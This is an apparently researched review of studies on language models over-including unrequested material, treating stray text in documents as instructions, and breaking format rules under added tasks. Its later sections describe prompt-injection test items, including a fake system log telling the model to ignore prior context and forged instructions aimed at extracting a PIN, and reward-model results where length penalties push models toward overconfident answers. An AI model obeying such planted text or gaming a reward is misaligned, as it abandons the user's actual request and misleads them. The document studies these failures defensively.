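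*MisleadQA* (2026) provides some evidence that models have trouble recognising scope. It tested whether models could tell if a piece of text applied to the situation in a question. They were right in at least 96% of cases when the text applied, but in only 62% when it didn't, even though the text stated its own scope. A model that makes this mistake will include unsuitable material even if it is trying to follow the rule.

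A scope rule can work very well when its boundary is easy to identify. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made claims the material didn't support on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material lowered these rates to 0% and 6%, respectively.

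The instruction also made Llama withhold an answer on a small share (7%) of the parts that the material did cover. Some of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, a model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a plain "No".

"Use only this text" is probably easier to follow than "use only an economic perspective" because the model can compare each claim with the text. In the meeting-notes example, a user could therefore replace "budget only" with "use only paragraphs 14, 31 and 52", but would have to find those paragraphs first.

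### Documents from other perspectives

Real searches rarely return ideal documents. When Kim and Kim supplied equal numbers of documents on the requested perspective and on other perspectives, precision fell from 47.5% to 38.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 48.8% to 45.9% for GPT-5. Entrainment may contribute, since words in the extra documents become more likely to appear in the answer.

Kim and Kim then retrieved passages with two ordinary search methods, one matching keywords and the other matching meaning. Fewer than half of the passages concerned the requested perspective. With these passages, the precision of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B was between 31.0% and 39.4%, always lower than the same model's precision with no documents. Retrieval can therefore make over-inclusion worse even if every passage is accurate and on topic.

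Better ranking by similarity is unlikely to fix this. The requested and unrequested explanations in PerspectiveBench are almost equally similar to the questions, so a search tool that selects for similarity can't separate them.

### Irrelevant facts about the user

Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later requests. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use these memories when they shouldn't. Its 1,700 test items draw on long conversations involving 20 speakers. In 418 of the items, the user asks something that doesn't call for personal information, and the model loses marks for bringing it up. The other items test whether memories make answers repetitive or too willing to agree with the user.

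Across six models and four memory systems, overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it. But a model without memory can hardly fail the irrelevance items, because it has no stored facts to bring up. Without memory, the four models in the main results scored between 95 and 100 on these items. The comparison therefore shows that memory creates a new way to fail, an almost inevitable result, but not how much worse these systems are than a well-designed memory system.

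Differences between memory systems are more informative. These are scores for questions wholly unrelated to the user's stored interests, where 100 means no unnecessary personal references:

| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
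| MemU | 38.0 | 25.7 | 27.3 |

Plain retrieval caused the fewest intrusions with every model, but it was worse than MEMOS at using memories when they mattered. On a separate recall test with GPT-4o-mini, plain retrieval scored 48.7 and MEMOS scored 77.9. However, Mem0 scored only 6.1 on that test and still caused many intrusions, so good recall alone doesn't explain them.

One cause is that the memory systems usually return something, even when the question is unrelated and the retrieved memories have little similarity to it. The models then gave each memory token more than twice as much attention, on average, as each token of the user's question. This attention may contribute to the intrusions, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that by changing it. In Rana's test of banned words, attention to the banned word was high whether or not the model used it.

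### Filtering memories

Hu and colleagues tested five ways of processing retrieved memories. Three prompted the model to judge whether each memory was relevant, and two condensed the memories into a shorter text. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods that helped most raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but often reduced performance on the recall test, by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall raised OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%.

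Filtering memories more strictly by similarity would remove some unrelated memories, but not all unsuitable ones. OP-Bench includes 100 questions on topics similar to a user's interests that aren't about the user. For these, MemU retrieved memories with an average similarity to the question of around 80%, which would pass most relevance filters.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) offers a fairer comparison because every version of each model has access to the user's history. It uses 200 synthetic users built from anonymised social media activity. Some versions read a user's full history of around 400,000 tokens, while others used notes of a few thousand tokens that the same model had written from it.

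Three of the tasks measure a model's restraint when handling general questions, sensitive life events and information the user has asked it not to use. When the models had notes instead of the full history, GPT-5.5's average score on these tasks fell from about 75 to 71, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from about 57 to 70. Whether memory makes a model more intrusive therefore depends on the model and on what memory is compared with.

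The kind of background also mattered more than its amount. Adding 40 posts about sensitive events to the notes lowered the average by 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 for Gemini, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed it by less than one point. Removing sensitive events from the full history raised the average by 5.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Gemini. Deleting such events may improve restraint, but the assistant then can't use them when the user wants help with one.

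Newer models still make some of these errors. On general questions that needed no personal information, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.3 when it searched the history with tools. GPT-5.5 scored 85.2 with the full history and 77.9 with notes.

### Irrelevant information from a business

A business may also add background that the customer never sees. Askour and Merimi (2026), in *When More Data Is Not Enough*, studied this using the catalogue of a large home-furnishing retailer. Two invented customers each asked for help renovating a bedroom to make it feel more spacious. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote search queries for the catalogue and ranked the results into a list of 25 recommendations.

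The researchers tested the request with every combination of five extra pieces of information, or signals, from none to all five. They ran each of the 32 combinations five times per customer, for 320 runs in total. In the prompt, they told the model to judge whether each signal was relevant and not to force irrelevant ones into the recommendations.

The score for each list runs from 0 to 1. It averages how well the products suit the request, how well they reflect the relevant signals and whether they obey the service's rules. Without any signals, the average was 0.82. The table shows how much each signal changed it:

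| Signal | Relevant to the request? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor's bedroom promotion | Yes | +0.029 |
| A social media trend for mirrors | Yes, but partly implied already | +0.012 |
| A sofa supplier's bankruptcy | No | −0.007 |
| A problem with candles in summer | No | −0.029 |
| Too much wallpaper in stock | No | −0.060 |

The wallpaper signal did the most harm. The model searched for wallpaper and wall cladding and recommended them, although the service's rules excluded these products. The candle signal almost never led to candles in the final list, but it still lowered the score because it influenced the searches, which found fewer useful products. The model largely ignored the sofa signal.

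Scores for suitability to the request barely changed when irrelevant signals were present. A customer might therefore see a reasonable list of bedroom products and not notice that some were included to clear stock, or that better ones were missing.

The best smaller sets of signals scored 0.94 and 0.92 for the two customers, compared with 0.88 and 0.76 for all five signals. These gaps could be due to chance, because repeated runs with the same signals often differed by more. The pooled results are stronger evidence. On average, each relevant signal raised the score by 0.023 and each irrelevant one lowered it by 0.034, and both uncertainty intervals exclude zero.

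The study covers only one request, and the researchers decided which signals counted as relevant after looking at 43 of the runs. A smaller check with GPT-6 Astra on 50 cases gave results in the same direction.

Askour and Merimi recommend choosing the relevant information before it reaches the model and enforcing rules at every stage. In their experiment, the ban on wallpaper applied to the search, but the ranking stage didn't enforce it. A program could have removed excluded products from the final list without relying on the model's judgement. That works for product categories, but no simple program can decide whether a sentence belongs to an economic explanation.

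### Whether training rewards longer answers

Kim and Kim suggest that language models include extra material because of their training. People who compare answers may prefer longer and fuller ones, the reward model learns this preference, and the language model learns to include all the information it has. They support the idea with earlier research but don't test it.

People may unconsciously associate length with quality when they rate answers, according to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025). The researchers trained reward models not to rely on length, varying how strongly they discouraged it, then had the models rank 50 answers to each prompt. Models that were discouraged more strongly ranked shorter answers higher. Developers can therefore weaken a preference for length, but this result doesn't show whether the shorter answers stayed closer to the request.

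Not all reward models score longer answers higher. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. A reward model unaffected by length should score the concise answer above the wrong one as often as it does the wordy answer.

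An older reward model chose the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. A general reward for length is therefore a poor explanation for why models trained with these newer reward models include unrequested material. The study didn't cover the private reward models of the largest companies.

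Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens when training penalises length directly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with this reward:

adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, making an answer 100 tokens longer cancels out four points from the reward model. The researchers compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

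The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers argue that a model that can't earn reward through length learns to use other features that the reward model scores highly, such as a confident tone.

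These experiments show that training can change answer length. None measured whether answers stayed within a requested scope, so they don't show that a preference for length causes over-inclusion. The PerspectiveBench results also suggest that shortening answers wouldn't be enough to keep them in scope. Reward for length may explain why models add material when the user hasn't set a limit, but it explains less well why they break an explicit rule about content.

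A direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward favours length, then measure their precision on questions with a stated scope. If the copy trained without the length preference wrote less but had the same precision, something else would have to explain the out-of-scope material, perhaps a failure to recognise where the scope ends.

### When extra material helps

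Raters can have good reason to prefer fuller answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias, but acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes request them. A thorough explanation with evidence is usually longer than a vague one, so training a model to ignore length completely could remove detail that users value.

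In the retail experiment, telling the model about the competitor's promotion also improved the recommendations, even though neither customer had mentioned it. Personal memories can help too when a request depends on them, which is why filtering them too strictly reduces performance on memory tests.

Leaving things out can also mislead. Kim and Kim warn that someone could produce one-sided accounts by using a model's ability to exclude other perspectives. They recommend following the scope the user requested and allowing broader coverage when the user hasn't set one.

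The user in the meeting-notes example did set a scope, so the office move doesn't belong in the answer even if it would interest the reader. If the user had asked for "anything that could affect the budget", a bullet about the cost of the move might have been the most useful one.

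## When text inside a document is mistaken for an instruction

The remark in paragraph 33 of the meeting notes, "(turn this into a table for the board)", could lead a model to return a table instead of three bullet points. Sometimes a model does the wrong task entirely. For example, it may solve a school maths problem that it was asked to translate into Chinese.

Ordinary documents often contain leftover text that looks like an instruction, because people leave review comments in drafts, forward emails with notes to colleagues, and copy web pages along with their menus and prompts.

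### Three remnants in one document

In May 2026, Su and colleagues published DistractionIF, which tests whether models mistake text inside a document for an instruction. Each item has one main instruction, such as to translate, polish or extract information from a text, and a text containing three stray instructions. These come from more than 40 types, including demands for a particular format, length, tone or role, and the researchers reworded them as side remarks, to-do notes or forwarded messages.

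In one item, the model must extract names, places, times and events from a report on a server failure. The comments below the report contain instructions unrelated to the extraction. Someone wants lines of at most 15 characters for a mobile alert, someone else reminds programmers to follow PEP8, a style guide for Python code, and a manager wants the key points of a weekly summary as a numbered list.

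The test presents its items in three ways:

- single-turn, with the request and the text in the same message
- multi-turn, with the text in one message and the request in a later one
- system-prompt, with the request in the developer's instructions and the text in the user's message

To pass, an answer must do the main task, ignore each of the three remnants and keep the right format. The score is the share of answers that meet all five criteria. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a pass rate of 66% would mean meeting each one 92% of the time, and a pass rate of 38% would mean 82%.

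### Larger Qwen3 models did worse

The clearest trend is in Qwen3, a family of open models. Without reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. Scores declined in all three presentations.

Letting the models reason before answering lowered the scores of the dense models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. But it raised the scores of all three mixture-of-experts models, which have 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters and use only some of them for each token. Su and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when a model is large enough and has a suitable architecture, but caution that their data can't fully separate the effects of size and architecture. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because reasoning hurt the 32-billion-parameter dense model but helped the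 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

Lee and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning accompanied more errors therefore doesn't hold for every model here.

Proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the open ones, although none resisted every remnant. The most capable models tested were therefore not the most easily distracted. The tendency for larger models to be less robust describes Qwen3 much better than language models in general.

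### The proposed cause

Su and colleagues attribute the decline to over-interpretation. In their account, a small model processes the text and its comments as one block, while a larger model distinguishes the comments from the main body and then follows them as if they were instructions for handling the body.

Their evidence comes from perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens:

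perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(token, given everything before it))

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The researchers took 131 single-turn items that Qwen3-235B had failed. They used six smaller Qwen3 models to measure the perplexity of its distracted answers and of the correct reference answers, then divided the first by the second. A high ratio means the smaller model found the distracted answers much less likely than the reference answers.

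| Model | Reference answers | Distracted answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

The ratio falls from the 1.7-billion-parameter model onwards, which fits the proposed explanation. But the distracted answers came from Qwen3-235B and the reference answers from Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models probably write more like Qwen3-235B than smaller ones do, so they might assign its answers lower perplexity whether or not those answers followed a remnant. Measuring the perplexity of Qwen3-235B's answers to the same requests without remnants would help separate the two effects.

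Larger models also predict most text better, which shrinks the ratio. If the logarithm of the perplexity had fallen for both kinds of answer by the same proportion as it did for the reference answers, the ratio would still have dropped from 2.24 to about 1.66 between the smallest and largest models in the table. General improvement at predicting text could therefore account for a good part of the decline.

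### Weaknesses in the test

Gemini 3 Pro wrote each item's text, reference answer and rubric in a single step. This keeps them consistent, but it may favour Gemini 3 Pro, which was also tested. People checked every rubric and corrected the roughly 2% that had errors.

GPT-4o judged the answers. Su and colleagues checked 200 of its judgments for each of several models and describe disagreements as rare, but they don't give a rate. When Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of a program, GPT-4o was more lenient. It may have been stricter in Su and colleagues' study because its instructions described the remnants and told it to check whether they had misled the model.

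A bigger problem is that no item has a version without the remnants. In the server example, an answer that numbers the extracted names fails one criterion, even if the model would have numbered them without the remnants. If larger Qwen3 models use more lists and headings by default, some of their failures aren't caused by distraction.

Some of the remnants also look more like attacks than leftover text. In one item, the model has to continue a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the text includes a supposed system log with an instruction to ignore all previous context. Scores on such items may partly reflect whether developers trained the model to resist deliberate attacks.

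### Other model families

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, tested a more extreme case, where the text to be processed is itself a task. They asked six models to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of 2,000 texts, such as maths problems, coding requests and passages followed by a question. GPT-4o judged whether the model had processed the text or carried out the task in it.

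Llama-3.1-8B passed an average of 16% across the 20 combinations of request and text, and Llama-3.1-70B passed 44%, so the larger model was more robust. But GPT-4o passed 47% and GPT-4o-mini 56%, although GPT-4o was grading its own answers. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, but GPT-4o is the more capable one. These results don't support a general rule that larger models are easier or harder to distract.

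Qwen models may be unusually susceptible. *KCIF* (2024) gave models instructions that didn't apply to the answer, such as adding one to a numerical answer when the answer was a word. For most such instructions, performance fell by 5–10% for Llama models, 10–15% for the strongest models of the time, and 20–30% for Qwen and Phi models. These instructions came from the user, not a document, and the Qwen models predate Qwen3, but the differences are still a reason not to generalise from one model family.

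Questions at the end of a passage were particularly distracting. The six models in Hwang and colleagues' test processed such passages correctly 5% of the time on average, compared with 74% for maths problems. They usually failed by answering the question. Performance was worse on longer passages. When the task was translation, GPT-4o passed 31% of items averaging 362 tokens but 2% of those averaging 3,007.

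### Warnings and the order of the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to treat everything in the document as text. When Hwang and colleagues tested translation with Llama-3.1-70B, they added a warning about any instruction or question in the input: "do not solve it; handle it as text". Accuracy rose from 92% to 96% on maths problems and from 70% to 75% on reasoning questions, but didn't change on coding requests. Even with the warning, accuracy on passages followed by a question was still only 13%. Asking the model to reason step by step changed accuracy by at most four points in either direction.

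In the same experiment, putting the request after the text lowered accuracy from 82% to 8% on coding requests and from 92% to 72% on maths problems. In DistractionIF, by contrast, Qwen3-8B passed 63.4% of items when the request came in a later message and 54.0% when the request and text were in the same message. Separating the messages may have helped more than the order did. A user who pastes in the meeting notes can't rely on either order, and deleting paragraph 33 would be safer if the user notices it.

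### Training a model to ignore remnants

Every model in the perplexity comparison assigned higher probability, on average, to the reference answers than to the distracted ones. Su and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to strengthen this existing tendency. They generated 2,000 single-turn items and trained Qwen3-8B on them with group relative policy optimisation. In this method, the model writes several answers to each item, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer's score was the share of the five rubric criteria it met.

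| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DistractionIF, single-turn | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| DistractionIF, multi-turn | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| DistractionIF, system-prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval | 82.07% | 82.99% |
| IFBench | 28.60% | 29.27% |

The largest gain, 15.5 percentage points, came in a presentation that the training didn't include. General instruction following also improved slightly on IFEval and on IFBench, which tests less familiar constraints.

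However, the training and test items came from the same process, so the results don't show whether the model would ignore unfamiliar types of remnants, or remnants in documents written by people. IFEval and IFBench also don't test whether the model still follows instructions in a document when the user wants it to, such as when someone pastes in a form and asks the model to complete it "following the notes in each box".

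The reward also has a weakness, because an answer that ignores all three remnants earns at least 0.6 out of 1 even if it does none of the task. The higher pass rates show that Qwen3-8B didn't learn to skip the task, since passing requires doing it. A developer who reused the reward could guard against this by giving no credit unless the answer does the main task.

The training also casts doubt on perplexity as an explanation, because it made Qwen3-8B more robust without much change in its perplexity ratio. The ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, still far below the smallest model's 2.24, but the average pass rate over the three presentations rose to 69.3%, above the smallest model's 65.97%.

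### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to rank instructions by where they come from. This ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, determines which instruction prevails when sources conflict (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's instructions, the user's settings, the user's message, and data and tool output. The model should follow both instructions if they are compatible and the higher-ranked one if they conflict.

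That last rule limits how much a hierarchy can help with remnants. The remark about a table conflicts with the user's request for bullets, so a model that follows the ranking would ignore it. But if the notes contained "(keep the tone upbeat)", nothing in the user's request would conflict with it, and the model would write an upbeat summary that nobody asked for. To prevent this, a model has to learn that instructions in a document have no authority unless the user or developer gives it to them. Developers give that authority to some files, such as a project's instructions for coding agents. These files cause a different problem when they are out of date.

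A model also has to identify the source of each instruction. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one message can contain several instructions, while training fixes the set of role labels. When a user pastes notes below a request, both have the label "user", so a ranking based on labels can't separate them. Such a ranking could help when the request is in the developer's instructions and only the notes are in the user's message.

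Research on instruction hierarchies has concentrated on open conflicts and attacks. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to work out which instruction ranks higher before it answers. For the training data, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the developer's instructions. The method covers only user and developer instructions, so it doesn't directly address text in documents. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for the same purpose, includes text that forges high-priority system instructions to extract a secret PIN. Wizwand's *Instruction Hierarchy Robustness on RealGuardrails Distractors*, a table of benchmark scores from March 2026, lists 0.88 for GPT-5-Mini and 0.95 for a variant called GPT-5-Mini-R. The variant may have been trained on IH-Challenge, but the table doesn't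 describe its training.

Zverev and colleagues instead changed how the model represents its input. Their method, ASIDE, applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so the word "table" has a different embedding in paragraph 33 than in the user's request. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better without losing performance on other tasks. They also resisted prompt injection better, even without safety training. But the application has to mark which tokens are data before the model reads them. It can do this if documents have a separate upload field, but not if the request and the notes arrive together in a single chat box.

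## How a demanding task makes a model break a format rule

A model can break a format rule even when the input contains nothing irrelevant. Suppose the user who wants three bullet points on the budget also asks for the website overspend as a percentage. A model might write three correct bullets, then break the rule by showing its arithmetic in a second list. Experiments from 2026 show that extra work often lowers compliance, but it is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from difficulty and how much from longer answers or unclear rules.

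### Adding a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compares these failures to lapses in prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later, such as pass on a message when a colleague arrives. People do this less reliably when they are busy with a demanding task.

To look for a similar pattern in language models, Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 types of rule. Each prompt asks for a piece of writing and sets a format rule, such as using only capital letters. A second task followed, introduced by "Additionally, please also complete the following". It was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more school arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. A program then checked the rule against the whole answer. The full study covers more than 8,000 prompts and three models. The table shows the percentage of answers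 that followed the rule:

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| News summary | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

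Compliance fell in all 18 comparisons, but harder tasks did not always lower it more. An arithmetic problem lowered o4-mini's compliance less than a trivia question did, and DeepSeek and Llama complied more often when given three arithmetic problems than when given one.

Small samples may explain the odd results for sets of three problems. The published percentages and margins of error are consistent with about 270 answers per model for one problem, 90 for sets of three and 54 for sets of five. Each run with the longer sets therefore probably used only some of the writing prompts, and a different mix of rules alone could change the score. The scores for sets of five have margins of error of about 12 or 13 points.

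Extra tasks also lengthened the average answer, from 538 tokens with no added task to 624 with one arithmetic problem and 1,150 with five. To isolate the effect of difficulty, an experiment would have to replace an easy problem with a hard one while keeping the number of tasks and the length of the answer the same.

### Rules that seem to cover only part of the answer

Mittal read 187 answers that completed the added task correctly but broke a rule the model had followed without that task. In 169 of them, the model followed the rule in one part of the answer but not in another. Some of these answers look more like a reasonable reading of the request than like forgetting.

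In one prompt, the model has to write a rap about Alexander the Great, finish the song with "Peace!" and write nothing after that. The added task is to summarise a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, so the checker failed the answer. The model could have passed by putting the summary first, but many people would also have assumed that the rule applied only to the song.

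In another case, o4-mini suggested three dog names in three bullets, as the prompt required. It then used four dashes to list the steps of an arithmetic problem, so the checker counted seven bullets.

DeepSeek was told not to use commas in its response. It used none when it rewrote a sentence, then used two in the arithmetic. Llama had to answer a trivia question entirely in capitals but twice wrote "Binnacle" with only the first letter capitalised.

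In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the rules appeared as a labelled list before the writing topic. With one rule and no arithmetic, all three models complied every time. With three arithmetic problems, compliance was 97% for o4-mini, 85% for DeepSeek and 100% for Llama, based on about 20 answers each. These losses are mostly smaller than in the main experiment, which suggests that a clearly separate rule is easier to apply to the whole answer. But this experiment did not include rules about closing phrases and JSON, a structured data format, which were among those the models broke most often in the main experiment.

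A user who wants a rule to cover everything in the reply can write, for example, "the whole reply must contain exactly three bullets". Asking for the calculation in a separate message would also remove the ambiguity.

### Closing phrases and prohibitions

The effect of an added task varied greatly between types of rule. These are the changes in compliance, in percentage points, after Mittal added one arithmetic problem:

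| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Answer in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use a set number of bullets | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Use only capital letters | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

With six prompts per type, a change of 17 points amounts to one prompt, so the exact figures mean little.

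Mittal concludes that models are most likely to break rules that apply at the end of an answer, because they write hundreds of tokens before the rule becomes relevant. A prohibition, by contrast, applies to every token. However, compliance with rules about JSON and bullets also dropped a lot, even though those rules don't apply only at the end. A second task also disrupts the closing-phrase rule most directly, because the second answer usually comes after the phrase.

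This problem doesn't affect the results from Purpura and colleagues, because each prompt has only one writing task, such as a marketing email. Some prompts required a special marker at the start of the text, and some required one at the end. DeepSeek-R1 8B included the opening marker 92.2% of the time and the closing one 84.9%. The gap was 4.5 points for Qwen3 8B and 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included both markers at least 99.8% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the closing marker. Rules about the end of a text seem harder for some models to follow, but much less so when the answer contains only one task.

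Rana found that a model often broke bans on words it was very likely to use but rarely broke bans on unlikely words. This is consistent with the strong results for prohibitions in Mittal's test, where the forbidden words came from the writing prompt and a model was unlikely to use them when solving an arithmetic problem.

Models break prohibitions more often when the forbidden item suits the task. Purpura and colleagues banned keywords chosen to fit the product in each prompt. Five open models avoided these keywords between 75% and 91% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more than 99% of the time.

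Models can also become less likely to obey prohibitions during a long session. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models investigate a simulated software fault and then write a detailed report on it. A file that the models read near the start contained eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports when the request came at turn 5, but in only 33% when it came at turn 16. Its compliance with rules that required text, such as a closing tag, stayed at 100%.

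Bullet points suit a report of this kind, which helps explain why the ban was hard to follow from the start. The final request was the same at every turn, though, so this doesn't explain the decline. Failures were more common in conversations with more tokens, but the number of turns made no clear difference. The model may also have copied the bullet format from its earlier answers, as models did in Robinette and colleagues' edited conversations.

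The decline isn't universal. Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules in the same test. Xu and colleagues found that average compliance with format rules across 14 models didn't drop between four and ten turns.

### What a reminder adds

Mittal reports that a reminder raised compliance to 90–100%. With one arithmetic problem, for example, the score rose from 83.6% to 94.8% for o4-mini and from 78.5% to 91.5% for DeepSeek. But the two prompts also differed in other ways, so the reminder may not account for the whole increase.

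The version with the reminder leaves out the original writing task. It states the rule under the words "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", gives the arithmetic problem, and ends with an instruction to follow all the formatting instructions. The model therefore has one task instead of two, and the rule plainly applies to the whole answer. The average answer was also about half as long (317 tokens, compared with 624). Any of these changes could have improved compliance.

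The experiment with labelled rules is a better test because it kept the writing task and changed only whether the prompt included the final reminder. With one rule and three arithmetic problems, the reminder raised compliance from 94% to 100% for o4-mini and from 80% to 90% for DeepSeek, while Llama was already at 100%. Each condition had only about ten prompts, so each increase amounts to roughly one answer.

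Across all 12 combinations of rules and arithmetic problems, these were the average shares of answers that followed every rule:

| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7% | 94.2% |

Each average covers about 120 prompts, so the gains are roughly seven, two and three answers. In some combinations, scores were lower with the reminder. The reminder may help a little, but it can't account for the large recovery in the main experiment.

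The evidence is stronger for a reminder that repeats the rule than for Mittal's general reminder to follow instructions. In Robinette and colleagues' tests of long conversations, restating a rule after each violation more than doubled Gemma 2 27B's compliance.

### When format rules damage the task

Format rules can also make a model worse at the task itself, but Mittal's most dramatic example doesn't isolate the rule's effect. o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy fell from 93% on single problems without a format rule to 27% on sets of three problems with one, and the paper gives no score for sets of three without a rule. o4-mini also scored higher on sets of five with a rule (53.7%) than on sets of three, which is hard to explain if the rule caused the drop.

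A fairer comparison uses single questions in both conditions:

| Task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| Multiple choice | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| Arithmetic | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |

The rules lowered scores by 3 to 11 points on arithmetic and multiple choice, and barely changed them on trivia. Scoring errors could explain part of this difference. The arithmetic checker reads the last number in the answer, and a required postscript could add a later one. If the multiple-choice checker can't find a standard phrase, it takes the first capital letter from A to D, which could come from any word in an answer written entirely in capitals. The trivia checker ignores capitalisation and searches the whole answer, so format rules are less likely to cause scoring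 errors there.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, from January 2026, measures the damage more systematically. The researchers gave a model a set of tasks and kept only those it solved. From each successful answer, they derived five rules that the answer already satisfied, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure. For example, if the model had solved a problem with two linear equations, a rule might require that method. They then gave the model the same task with the rules added and calculated:

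SustainScore = tasks still solved with the rules ÷ tasks solved without them

If a model solves 80 tasks, and still solves 72 of them after the rules are added, its SustainScore is 90%. The rules shouldn't make the task impossible, because the model has already produced an answer that meets them.

The average SustainScore of the 21 models ranged from 64.1% to 91.4%. These are some of the results:

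| Model | Mathematics | Questions combining several facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

A good score for following instructions didn't guarantee a good SustainScore. GPT-4.1 mini satisfied 90.9% of IFEval's rules, but when rules were added to coding tasks it had already solved, it solved only about half of them again.

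Only part of this loss comes from the rules. The test starts with tasks the model has solved, so any change to the prompt can only keep the score at 100% or lower it. To control for length, the researchers rewrote the mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with rules, without changing their meaning. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of the rewritten problems, compared with 89.4% of the problems with rules. The loss from rewriting is about half as large as the loss with rules, though the researchers call it negligible. They ran this control only for mathematics, although the losses on the other tasks were usually larger.

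Some failed answers contained a correct solution in the wrong form, for example without its units. The researchers also checked 200 of the derived rules and found five that didn't match the answers they came from. If errors are equally common across all rules, about 12% of tasks would have at least one faulty rule among their five.

Length and keyword rules did the most damage when the researchers added one rule at a time. The smaller models' average SustainScore was about 77% with either type of rule, compared with 85% with a structure rule. Keyword rules were especially harmful in code, perhaps because a required or forbidden word can change how a program works.

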